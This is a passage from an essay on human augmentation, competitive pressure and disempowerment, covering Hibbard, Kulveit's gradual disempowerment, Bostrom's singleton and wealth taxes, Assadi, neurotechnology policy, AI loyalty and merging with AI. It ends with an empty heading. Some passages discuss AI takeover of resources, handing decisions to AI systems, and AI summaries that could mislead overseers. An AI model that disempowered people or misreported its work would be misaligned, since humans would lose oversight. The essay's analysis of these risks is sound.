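Hibbard's main objection to dominance concerns the social contract, by which he means the laws, morals and conventions people live by. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined a contract that gave rulers and subjects different rights. Modern societies give everyone the same basic rights and attach special powers only to offices, which people hold temporarily. Hibbard thinks this arrangement depends on people having roughly the same intelligence, and that vastly more intelligent minds would exclude everyone else from important decisions "just as adults exclude children now".

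He expects unequal legal rights to follow, because the law already treats people differently according to their mental abilities. His examples include separate courts for children, the insanity defence and a 2002 US Supreme Court ruling against executing people with intellectual disabilities, all of which protect people. He also mentions the compulsory sterilisation of people with intellectual disabilities in the United States and elsewhere, which was an atrocity. These precedents show that the law can treat differences in mental ability as important, but not whether it would protect or abuse unaugmented people.

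One could reply that equal rights don't require equal intelligence. An economics professor and a man who has never heard of inflation each have one vote. The philosopher John Rawls compared the basis of equality to being inside a circle, where all the points are equally inside even though some are nearer the centre. If a person needs only a sufficient level of reason and moral sense to count as an equal, he still counts as one when his augmented neighbour is more intelligent.

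The reply is convincing about what people are owed, but it doesn't show that they would get it. Hobbes thought people had reason to accept common rules partly because even the weakest could kill the strongest. David Hume concluded in 1751 that if rational creatures lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing securely. A society that based its rules only on mutual advantage could treat unaugmented people this way. A society that based them on Rawls's circle would have a reason not to, though the augmented might be tempted to draw a smaller circle.

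Unaugmented people would also be worse off than the children they are compared to. Children grow up, and the adults who decide for them were once children and usually love them. Unaugmented people would remain excluded for life, and people augmented from birth might have no memory of being like them.

### When nobody needs a group's work

People can have equal legal rights and still lose the means of defending them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and thinking. Voting and consumer choice are visible ways of influencing these systems, but their dependence on workers, taxpayers and soldiers may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labour. Governments that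 needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will end this dependence for everyone. Competitors could then replace people in one institution after another, and wealth gained in the economy could buy influence over politics and culture. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. In their milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people remain prosperous but lose influence over where the economy goes. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy appears wealthy.

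The same mechanism could operate between augmented and unaugmented people. If unaugmented workers do most of a country's work, a strike stops the economy and the government has to negotiate. If they do 3% of the work, employers can wait until the strikers give up. Hibbard describes a military version, in which intelligent weapons let a small group rule without needing ordinary citizens as soldiers.

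One somewhat reassuring difference is that the augmented would still be people, many with unaugmented parents and friends. Retired people are an encouraging precedent. They do little paid work, yet many democracies give them generous pensions because they vote, and because workers have elderly parents and expect to be old themselves. Unaugmented people could keep their votes and family ties, but the augmented wouldn't expect to become unaugmented, so the unaugmented would have weaker protection than pensioners do. That protection would weaken further as family ties became more distant.

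In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict and organised resistance. He argues that in these scenarios feedback makes each loss of influence lead to more, and nothing counteracts this. Real people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and bring down even a sound bank. Expectation of advanced AI could likewise set off social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Fear of dominance by the augmented could produce protests or bans while most workers still had no implants.

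This makes people less likely to lose power quietly, but the loss would be just as bad if it happened. Workers who strike while employers still need them can win concessions that their grandchildren couldn't. If they wait until the loss of power is obvious, they may have little left to bargain with except violence, which would hurt them too.

### Whether augmentation could raise moral status

Moral status concerns what someone is owed for their own sake. Most people think a mouse has some and a person has more, which is why they allow painful medical experiments on mice that they would never allow on people. If a sufficiently augmented person had higher status than an ordinary one, it might also be permissible in some cases to sacrifice ordinary people for the augmented.

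The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that such "post-persons" are possible. In his view, rocks have no moral status, animals that can feel have some and persons have more, and he sees no good reason to think the scale ends with us. He can't say which ability would raise someone above ordinary persons, but he doesn't find this surprising, because a mouse can't understand what gives people their status either. He thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, because ordinary people could then be sacrificed for their benefit.

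Buchanan argued in 2009, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*, that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and answer to others for their conduct has the status of a person, and being better at these things doesn't confer a higher status. People already accept this about one another. A brilliant judge may deserve more trust in court, but her intelligence doesn't entitle her to a kidney before a slow-witted gardener.

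Buchanan's argument seems stronger for now, because Agar has to appeal to a property that nobody can describe. But people can't rule out a higher threshold that they would fall below. If mice had been able to think about it, they might have found it equally natural to put the highest threshold at feeling pain.

Even if no threshold gives augmented people higher moral status, they might believe in one because it suited them. They could also get priority for treatment without claiming higher status. If an operation would give an augmented patient 300 more years of life and an unaugmented one 30, someone who gave every year equal weight would operate on the augmented patient. Buchanan's threshold rules out treating unaugmented people as a lesser kind of being, but it doesn't by itself rule out allocating every scarce treatment by the size of the benefit.

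### Domination by benevolent superiors

Even if augmented rulers believed in equality and treated everyone well, many people would still feel that something was wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains this in *Republicanism* (1997) with the example of a slave whose master is kind. The master never interferes, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him. Pettit calls the slave dominated because the master could interfere at will and the slave has no way to hold him to account.

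On this view, unaugmented people could be unfree even if no one ever harmed them. They would have reason to flatter the powerful and avoid annoying them, as the slave does. Kulveit and colleagues compare people under a wholly machine-run economy to farm cattle, whose food and shelter come from systems they neither understand nor influence.

Pettit objects to power that the people subject to it can't control, so not every difference in power is domination. A surgeon has complete power over an unconscious patient, but the patient chose her, can sue her and may find another surgeon next time. If Pettit's standard condemned the mere possibility of interference, it would condemn every society, because a large enough majority could always unite against someone. Augmented judges or ministers wouldn't be dominators if ordinary voters could remove them and had a realistic chance of knowing when to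 do so.

The opposite view, that people who know best should rule, is much older than augmentation. John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861 that better-educated voters should have more votes, and that people who couldn't read, write and do basic arithmetic should have none. The philosopher David Estlund objects in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule. A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet. However, a bad diet affects mainly the neighbour, while a government's mistake about a pandemic affects everyone, so the case for giving experts power is stronger in politics than in personal choices such as diet.

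In a recent guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog favours handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their priorities accordingly. The blogger considers this much better than either keeping humans in control or being dominated by whatever "haphazard mix of humans and AIs emerges naturally". This argument for rule by superior minds therefore doesn't support leaving the matter to competition. The most augmented people might have come to power because they saved more or drove harder bargains, not because they had the judgement and willingness to listen that someone choosing wise rulers would look for.

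### The loss of a shared human nature

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on a human essence that everyone shares despite differences in skin colour, beauty and intelligence. He calls this essence "Factor X" and doesn't reduce it to any single trait. He fears that if some people transformed themselves into something superior, equality would have no basis. He also thinks good and bad traits depend on one another, so people who could never feel jealous, for example, might also be unable to love.

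Hibbard agrees that changing human nature is dangerous, but considers it inevitable because people so strongly want health, long life and better minds, so he prefers regulation to a ban. This doesn't resolve the problem about equality, which also concerns Hibbard. A better reply is that rights don't require a common nature as specific as Fukuyama's. Killing a visitor from another planet who could talk and reason would be murder whether or not she had Factor X. Fukuyama's point about jealousy and love is harder to dismiss, because designers who removed a trait they disliked might discover its uses too late.

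The political scientist Charles Rubin, in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, criticises writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thinks a person is a pattern that could move from a body to a machine. Rubin doubts that much of the person would survive the move. A machine with perfect memory, new senses and much faster thoughts might be related to its human original only as an adult is to the baby he can't remember being. Its idea of a good life might have little in common with ours, so people can't know that its world would be superior. Rubin compares them to our distant lemur-like ancestor, which could never have imagined a good human life.

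Rubin's lemur example supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Human lives may well be better than lemurs' lives even though no lemur could have known it. And if people can't judge a posthuman world to be superior, they can't judge it to be inferior either. The example still supports caution, because people can postpone an irreversible change but can't undo it. But this argument is weaker when the gap between augmented and unaugmented people is smaller, since someone whose implant gave her a perfect memory could still tell her unaugmented friends whether she liked it.

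Hanson (2025) replies in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* to the claim that AI systems will have alien values and no joy. He argues that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, and that human values already change quickly through culture. He answers the objection that AI would change faster by saying that he doesn't see why clock time should matter compared with the rate of events that the important creatures experience.

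Clock time does matter for people who remain unaugmented. If the augmented go through what feels like a thousand years of cultural change in 20 calendar years, an unaugmented woman will have aged by only 20 and will have to live among people who have become strangers to her. Hanson (2012), commenting on *Intelligence Explosion*, attributed worries about the values of AI to the more general tendency of faster change to increase conflict between generations. Augmentation could create that conflict among people of the same age.

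### Four possible outcomes

The objections depend on different features of dominance, so they don't all apply to every outcome. The table shows which ones apply in each of four possible futures.

| Objection | Everyone augments equally | A prosperous unaugmented minority has no power | Free choices leave nobody unaugmented | The dominant are not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal standing | No | Yes | During the transition | Yes, if conscious people remain |
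| Lost bargaining power | Only in relation to machines | Yes | During the transition | Yes, if conscious people remain |
| Higher moral status | No | Yes, if it is possible | During the transition, if it is possible | Not if status requires consciousness |
| Domination | No | Yes | During the transition | Yes, if conscious people remain |
| Loss of shared human nature | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

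**Everyone augments equally.** If everyone gained the same abilities at the same time, nobody would dominate anyone, and people would share a new nature instead of dividing into two kinds. The transhumanist defence is strongest here, provided that the new abilities improve people's lives and don't merely keep people equal to one another. Fukuyama could still object that designers had damaged traits they didn't understand. Kulveit and colleagues' argument could also apply, because if the augmentation consisted of AI that did nearly all the work, people with identical devices and equal votes could still collectively lose influence to the machines.

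In one possible outcome, unaugmented people are a prosperous minority with no say in anything important. They have good food, good doctors and rising incomes, so there would be little to object to if only comfort mattered. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of such a future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing while their influence within modern states remains small.

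The unaugmented would be permanently shut out of political influence, unlike small minorities in today's democracies, who lose most votes but can usually join coalitions, persuade others and hold office. The prosperity of the unaugmented would also depend on the augmented majority's goodwill. If there were a 1% chance each year that the majority withdrew its support, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 40%. The objections from unequal standing, lost bargaining power and domination therefore apply fully, even if nobody is yet poor or mistreated.

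Unaugmented humanity could disappear through free choices, as a language can when parents decide, one family at a time, to raise their children in another. Nobody would then be excluded for being unaugmented, though more augmented people could still have power over less augmented ones. Hanson's defence fits this outcome best, because the successors really would be the descendants of the people they replaced.

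The quality of the choices matters more here than the number of people who made them. The last few families without implants might give in only because nobody would otherwise hire their children, which would be indirect coercion. Even if every choice were free, each generation might approve a small change in its children until the tenth had values that the first would have found repulsive. Rubin's doubts about continuity would then apply. If the choices were free and the later people lived well, the remaining complaint would be that a valuable way of life had vanished, which is a real loss but not an injustice to anyone.

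**The dominant might not be conscious.** Uploads that handed over more and more of their thinking might eventually feel nothing, without becoming any less effective. The transhumanist defence would then fail, because no one would be living the more capable lives that were supposed to justify the change. Hanson doubts that joy is rare in minds shaped by selection, which is a reason to expect a different outcome but doesn't make an unconscious one desirable. The liberal defence might still show that everyone had acted within their rights, but not that the result was good.

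If unconscious rulers governed conscious people, every loss those people suffered would count, and the rulers would feel no pleasure that could offset it. Questions of domination and unequal rights would no longer arise if no conscious people remained, because no one could be wronged. Bostrom calls such a world an uninhabited society, however rich and complex.

Unconscious machines aren't bad in themselves, however. Bostrom thinks many would be harmless and some very useful, since even robots that owned property could increase the total resources available to conscious beings. They become dangerous when they take over what conscious beings need. If a society couldn't tell whether its most successful members were still conscious, it would therefore have good reason to ensure that people who certainly were conscious kept enough of its wealth.

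## Ways to limit or steer the competition

According to Bostrom, a society that wanted conscious, worthwhile lives to survive competition would have only two options. It could stop their competitors from coming into existence or change what competition rewards. Individuals couldn't solve the problem by choosing such lives for themselves, because more efficient minds would still outgrow them.

### Preventing unwanted minds

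Preventing unwanted changes looks easiest with uploads, since a computer could check that each copy matched the original before running it. Among biological people, doctors might screen embryos for unwanted mutations. But such checks wouldn't stop values from drifting as minds learned and developed, so a society determined to avoid bad surprises might have to forbid enhancement, personal experiments and social reform. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it would be undesirable in itself.

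Prevention is also difficult because some people would already give up leisure in order to multiply, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for cases where the danger is clear and preventing it would require little sacrifice. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

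He also suggests "safety pacts" for minds that alter themselves. Before the change, an upload would authorize a trusted friend, or an unaltered copy of itself, to undo the change within a fixed period. Someone with an implant could make a similar agreement with her family and surgeon, provided the surgeon could undo the effects. Such a pact would protect people from changes their earlier selves would have rejected, but not from rivals who never signed one.

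### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom's main proposal is to change what competition rewards by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the greatest gains. He prefers this to a ban, which would be simple but would also stop the most productive outsourcing.

Suppose that minds that outsource everything increase their wealth by 5% a year, while eudaemonic minds manage 4%. If each kind holds half of all wealth, an annual tax of 0.5% on the outsourcers' wealth, paid to the others, brings both to 4.5%, and neither gains on the other. In general, if eudaemonic minds hold a share s of all wealth and grow g points a year more slowly, the tax needed to keep their share constant is

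g × s

Keeping a tenth of all wealth in eudaemonic hands would therefore take a tax of only 0.1%.

The formula also shows how far a given tax would limit dominance. If augmented people's wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and they pay an annual wealth tax of 2% that goes to everyone else, their share of total wealth stops rising at 80%. With a tax of 5%, it stops at 50%. This assumes that the recipients invest the money. If they spend it, the augmented share keeps rising, but more slowly.

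A tax on augmentation would have to distinguish useful augmentation from wasteful augmentation. In the augmentation game between Clara and David, each person's augmentation takes 5 from the other and may also give the other a benefit e. A tax of 5 − e would charge for the net harm. Augmenting gains the user 2 before tax, so it would remain worthwhile only if e were greater than 3, which is also the condition for both to be better off when both augment. A tax office could not measure e for every device, but it could set higher rates for lawyers, who mostly compete with one another, than for doctors, whose patients benefit.

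Bostrom gives several reasons for subsidizing eudaemonic minds. Two are dangers from his scenarios, theft or unfair lobbying by powerful competitors and the gradual loss of eudaemonic values. Another is that the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, so people have an incentive to let others pay for it. These reasons address an objection an economist might raise, that people who value music and friendship can pay for them without a subsidy, and that governments don't normally tax investment to make people consume more.

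Suppose that a £10 million fund would ensure that eudaemonic minds survive, and that each of a million people would gladly give £50 for that. Together they value it at five times its cost, but each person's £10 share makes almost no difference to the outcome, so each may keep the money and hope that the others pay. This free-rider problem is the best of the three arguments for a subsidy, because it holds even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. The danger of theft is mainly a reason for better courts and limits on lobbying.

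### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do it

A country that taxed its most productive minds would grow more slowly than a rival that didn't. Bostrom argues that selection would then occur among countries instead of individuals, and that the country with the tax would have to drop it or lose influence. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton would have no outside rivals, but it would still have to prevent anyone inside from growing strong enough to overthrow it.

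A protective country would suffer sooner if it protected more, or if the protected minds were less efficient. For the same example, the table shows how long a rival that started at equal size and protected nobody would take to become twice as large.

| Share of wealth kept in eudaemonic hands | Eudaemonic minds grow 1 point a year more slowly | Eudaemonic minds grow 10 points a year more slowly |
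|---|---|---|
| 10% | 690 years | 69 years |
| 50% | 140 years | 14 years |
| 90% | 77 years | 8 years |

Bostrom's argument is much stronger for uploads, whose populations could double in days, than for people with implants. A country whose unaugmented citizens were only slightly less productive could support them for generations before its neighbours pulled far ahead. And a country can fall behind without losing its independence, as many small and relatively poor countries show.

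Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful AI, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a widely shared moral code that people reliably enforce. He thinks that better surveillance or lie detection could help a singleton form, and that history shows a long trend towards political integration, which would end in a singleton if it continued.

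### Three conditions that could stop competitive pressure

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future" without any of them. In such a future, competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

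Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win conflicts over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but hunter-gatherers still had to move away, take up farming or die. No one made this choice for humanity. An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition, though, and the descendants of those farmers eventually became far richer than any hunter-gatherer.

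Bostrom counts world government as a form of singleton, so the other two conditions are the real test of his conclusion. Assadi gives the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, a case made famous by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, as an example of coordination without a government. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone got a turn at the good places. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way on a larger scale to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

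Bostrom could call a worldwide and permanent version of such an agreement a singleton, because his definition includes stable alliances, so the disagreement is partly about words. But the Alanya fishers needed a common authority only over where people fished, and a treaty on copying uploads could likewise leave countries independent in everything else.

Agreements on augmentation would be harder to enforce than the rules at Alanya, where a boat in the wrong place was easy to see. Countries might hide what they were doing, or sign a treaty and break it once they had grown stronger. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries place large sums in escrow with a third party and forfeit the money if they break the agreement. Technology might make cheating easier to detect, but it could just as well help countries cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear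 inspection that looked honest but secretly falsified the results. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would have let a country take credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

A strong defensive advantage is a better counterexample to Bostrom's argument, because it removes the need for coordination. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could keep their way of life however many farmers lived on the mainland. Nuclear weapons now give poor countries some of the same protection. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more influence than an economy that size otherwise would. A country that restricted augmentation might also deter an invasion by richer neighbours, but it would find it harder to stop its most ambitious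 citizens from emigrating or its customers from buying cheaper goods abroad.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Someone who gives each of these a 50% chance should put the probability at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they could give each of the three a 20% chance, which means being 80% confident that each safeguard will appear if the earlier ones don't. The calculation assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first. Assadi uses the formula to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't defend any particular figures.

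One could object that competition already leaves plenty of room for choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. If growth and innovation eventually slowed down, competition would have more time to eliminate such practices. This is much less of a concern for the first generations of people with implants than for the distant future.

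### The dangers of a singleton

A singleton strong enough to control evolution could also oppress everyone permanently. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that under a global totalitarian state nobody could look abroad and see a better way of life. The rulers could also let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation could even help them, because "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only those changes that threaten the regime.

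Even well-meaning rulers of a singleton would lose an important way of discovering their mistakes. A government can now compare its policies with those of its neighbours and copy what works. If a singleton subsidised the minds it believed to be conscious but used the wrong test, it would support the wrong minds everywhere, and there would be no other government with a better test to copy.

Hanson worries that a world government would decay. In Assadi's summary of his view, legal systems, software and firms seem to deteriorate much as organisms age. A healthier competitor can now replace a decaying firm or overtake a decaying state. A world government would have no such competitor, so its performance could get steadily worse.

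Bostrom replies that a singleton could be minimal and leave most people's lives undisturbed. It could also let people experiment, then intervene if a development turned out badly. This is a fair answer to the objection that a singleton must stagnate, but it is less convincing on tyranny, because a government that can stop any dangerous development can also stop a peaceful opposition. Bostrom's tax system might make even a minimal singleton quite intrusive, because officials would have to know how much of its thinking each mind outsourced.

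He accepts that a singleton would reduce some risks but could increase others, including the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime, and he treats which policies to support now as a separate question. Assadi adds that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may accomplish little. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition is likely to fail.

These risks make it hard to justify creating a singleton because of people with implants, whose advantage would probably grow slowly enough for ordinary laws to respond. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination among countries than world government. Countries can also extend a narrow treaty if it proves too weak, whereas a tyranny might be impossible to undo. The case for stronger powers would improve if uploading became possible, but even then countries might only need to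 agree on limits to copying.

### The ban on polyurethane swimsuits

Competitive swimming is a small example of successful restraint. In 2008 and 2009, swimmers began to race in suits made partly or entirely of polyurethane, which compressed the body, reduced drag and helped them float. At the 2009 world championships in Rome they set 43 world records. Swimmers who would have preferred an ordinary suit had little choice but to switch if they wanted to win. The international federation, then called FINA, banned the suits from the beginning of 2010 and required textile ones that covered less of the body. It let the records set in the banned suits stand, and some lasted for more than a decade.

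The ban on polyurethane swimsuits worked because one federation controlled the championships and the official records. Swimmers could still go faster in the suits privately, but they couldn't win medals in them. A society that restricted augmentation would not have that control over the rewards, because investors and employers elsewhere could still make money with augmented workers.

Officials could also see what a swimmer was wearing, whereas an employer might not know whether an applicant had an implant or had used AI for her work samples. Swimmers could change their suits in minutes, while someone with an implant might need another operation. The public lost little when races became slightly slower, but it could lose a great deal if a ban on memory implants extended to doctors and scientists.

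Restraint is more likely to succeed in contests that resemble a swimming race. Chess federations forbid players to consult computers during a game, and universities can hold examinations without electronic devices. A medical school could similarly decide that implants must not affect admission. But its rule would apply only until the examination ended, and the hospitals that later hired its graduates might prefer the augmented ones.

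### What governments and institutes propose

Most official measures up to late 2026 concern neural data or coercion by a particular person or institution. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. Curtis, who works for UNESCO, calls it the first global standard in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*. It affirms mental privacy and "cognitive liberty", roughly the freedom to control one's own mind. In a report dated August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to prohibit the compulsory use of neurotechnology in criminal justice, including brain-based lie detection. He also wants neural data to have the highest level of legal protection, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). Neither his recommendations nor UNESCO's are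 binding on member states.

Moens writes in *Neural privacy* that California, Colorado and Montana already have binding laws on brain data, and that Chile's constitution protects brain activity. He also reports that the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such protections, studied the privacy policies of 30 consumer companies and found that most set no limits on how the company could use customers' brain data.

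European Union rules depend heavily on whether a device is medical. Mahieu (2025) explains in *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom* that medical devices must go through rigorous trials, while consumer devices need only meet general product-safety rules and, if they process data, the EU's digital laws. An augmentation sold to healthy people as a wellness headset could therefore face less scrutiny than a treatment for the sick.

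Privacy laws could limit competition slightly by stopping employers from collecting brain data and using it to rank staff by how well they concentrate. A 20-person citizens' jury commissioned by the UK's data protection regulator in 2026 strongly opposed such monitoring. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* reports that the jurors also doubted whether employees could really opt out, given their employer's power over them. But employers could still see who finishes more work without brain data, and privacy laws wouldn't protect Clara, the translator, from losing clients to faster rivals.

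A study by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations addresses competition more directly. It concludes that no single existing set of rules is enough and makes nine recommendations. The table gives an assessment of what each could do about pressure to augment and growing wealth gaps.

| Recommendation | Main concern | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate by use case, not just by technology | Harmful uses | Potentially large, if it leads to rules for particular contests or jobs |
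| Protect the right to refuse | Coercion | Large only if people who refuse can still earn a living |
| Address equity early | Unequal access | Narrows the gap between users, but may increase pressure on people who refuse |
| Protect neural data | Privacy | Small |
| Promote reversibility | Safety | Makes it easier to leave the race, but doesn't reduce the reward for staying |
| Require lifecycle accountability | Safety | Protects users from being stranded with outdated implants |
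| Coordinate regulators nationally and internationally | Gaps between rules | Makes it harder to avoid limits by moving elsewhere |
| Monitor technology development | Early warning | None by itself, but gives governments more time to act |
| Consider social acceptability | Public consent | Uncertain |

The right to refuse augmentation would do the most for people who don't want it, but a ban on forced implants wouldn't help Clara, whose clients have chosen faster translators. To protect her too, a government would need to give her an income, retraining or a share of the gains from augmentation.

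Reversibility is mainly a safety measure, but it would also ease one of Sparrow's worries about obsolescence. People would be less likely to get stuck with an old model if surgeons could safely remove it. Accountability over a device's lifetime would also reduce that risk. Curtis mentions patients whose implants lost support when the manufacturer closed down or withdrew, and the same could happen to healthy users.

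Some legal scholars doubt that neurotechnology needs its own laws. Jan Christoph Bublitz, for example, argued in 2022 against a proposed set of new "neurorights", partly because its supporters treated the brain as too exceptional. Existing law covers privacy, bodily integrity, medical devices and discrimination at work. A law specific to neurotechnology can also miss other technologies that reveal the same things. If an employer can infer from a worker's typing that she is tired, a law on brain signals does little for her privacy. UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026) describes research into whether current European law is adequate or new rights are needed.

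This objection is especially strong for competition. A person who uses AI agents on a laptop may gain a far larger advantage than any implant of 2026 could give, and a law on neural data doesn't apply to her. RAND's advice to regulate by use would avoid part of this problem, because a rule about what candidates may use in an examination can cover both implants and laptops. There is still a good case for special rules on devices that stimulate the brain, since they carry medical risks that a laptop doesn't.

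International rivalry makes governments less willing to restrain augmentation, much as Bostrom's argument predicts. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* (2025), a paper on American policy, warns that China and Russia are developing augmentation through "ethically permissive approaches" that threaten the United States' lead. The Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the future* describes neurotechnology as a centre of global technological rivalry and urges Europe to strengthen its industry. The same institute helped to write the nine recommendations, so it evidently thinks Europe can speed up development and still protect people who refuse augmentation. That is possible with data protection and a ban on forced implants, which do little harm to a country's competitiveness. Taxes high enough to stop augmented people from pulling ahead would do more harm, because augmented people could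 move to a country without such taxes.

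## Designing AI to serve people who differ in augmentation

Governments may hesitate to tax augmented people who can move abroad, but the companies that build AI also shape the competition, because AI is the form of augmentation that most people use. An AI may not be safe to give to everyone even if it does exactly what its user wants. If a landlord and a tenant each have an honest, law-abiding and completely loyal agent to negotiate the rent, and the landlord's agent is more capable, the tenant will probably pay more, even though neither agent has malfunctioned. In Anthropic's trial market, people with more capable agents did get better deals.

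### Users, all users and everyone else

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 90 are augmented. The court, the clinic and the benefits office have counters where clerks serve people in person. The augmented do all their business through AI and want to close the counters. This would save each of them £100 a year in tax but cost each unaugmented person £2,000 a year in missed payments and fees to intermediaries. Six of the ten unaugmented people can't afford augmentation, and the other four have refused it.

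An AI that served only its own user would help each of the 90 campaign for closure. Its developer could serve all users equally by giving them the same model at the same speed, but that would change nothing in this town because the ten aren't users. Only an AI that also considered non-users would weigh the total of £20,000 that closing the counters costs the ten against the £9,000 it saves the others.

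An AI that considers non-users is less loyal to its user. A client who suspected her lawyer of quietly weighing the other side's interests would look for another lawyer. Also, nobody has authorised an AI company to decide what the town owes its minority. Adding up everyone's gains and losses can even harm the minority. If closure cost each of the ten only £500, they would lose £5,000 in total, and an AI that maximised net gain would help to close the counters.

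Legal ethics suggests a compromise. A lawyer takes her client's side but mustn't lie to the court or forge evidence. An AI could likewise work for its user while refusing to deceive or exploit other people, including people who have no AI. It would help the 90 argue their case but wouldn't invent figures about how few people use the counters. This seems a sensible default for an AI sold to the public, because the limits are the same for everyone and users can know them in advance. But even if the 90 all campaigned honestly, they would probably still defeat ten people who had no help.

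### The case for merging with AI

If people and AI became a single system, the question of whom the AI served might seem to disappear. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for such a merger in a 2017 blog post. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile essay, quotes his reasoning that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and called merging "probably our best-case scenario". A merger, as he used the word, could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that he thought the merger had already begun with phones, search engines and social media.

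Elon Musk made a similar case when he presented Neuralink's technology in 2019. He said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection to the brain would let them go along for the ride. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk sees Neuralink's first patient, who moves a cursor by thought, as a sign of a future in which humans and machines become one.

In January 2026 Altman and five co-founders, three of them researchers, launched Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company, with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. In its launch post, quoted by Observer, the company promises interfaces that are "safe and accessible for anyone to use" and speaks of "decades rather than years". It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue.

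OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains the investment by saying that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. OpenAI also expects AI to interpret the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". A user would therefore depend on an AI to work out what she meant. If it misread her intent, or interpreted it in its maker's favour, a faster connection could leave her with less control, because she would have less time to notice the error or bias. OpenAI and Altman, who co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, stand to profit if people accept the case for merging.

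*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, makes the argument most explicitly. Pugnet argues that AI is becoming more capable while people's ability to direct and understand it stays the same, partly because they steer it through keyboards and screens. He calls this the "bandwidth problem". He thinks constraining AI from outside, or "alignment-by-control", can work for the next few years, but only "alignment-by-integration" will last. In his view, the brain could serve as a blueprint for an aligned mind, brain recordings could teach AI what people want more directly than their writing does, and a higher-bandwidth connection to AI could help people keep up. He expects people to lose the chance to set the terms once AI is too powerful to steer.

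AI could learn from brain recordings without a merger, since volunteers could supply the data and everyone could use the resulting AI. But the volunteers would have to be representative of the whole population. If only the town's 90 augmented people wore the recording devices, the AI would learn mostly what they wanted.

The wider channel is the weaker part of the case for merging. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments wrote more than 17,600 words a minute. If an implant let someone who reads 250 words a minute read ten times faster, she could follow about a seventh of that AI's output, or about one word in 7,000 if she ran a thousand such AIs. She would have to rely on summaries, as a chief executive does instead of reading all her company's emails. Those summaries would need to be honest, and making an AI summarise honestly is a problem of control that more bandwidth doesn't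 solve.

### Whether augmented people could keep up

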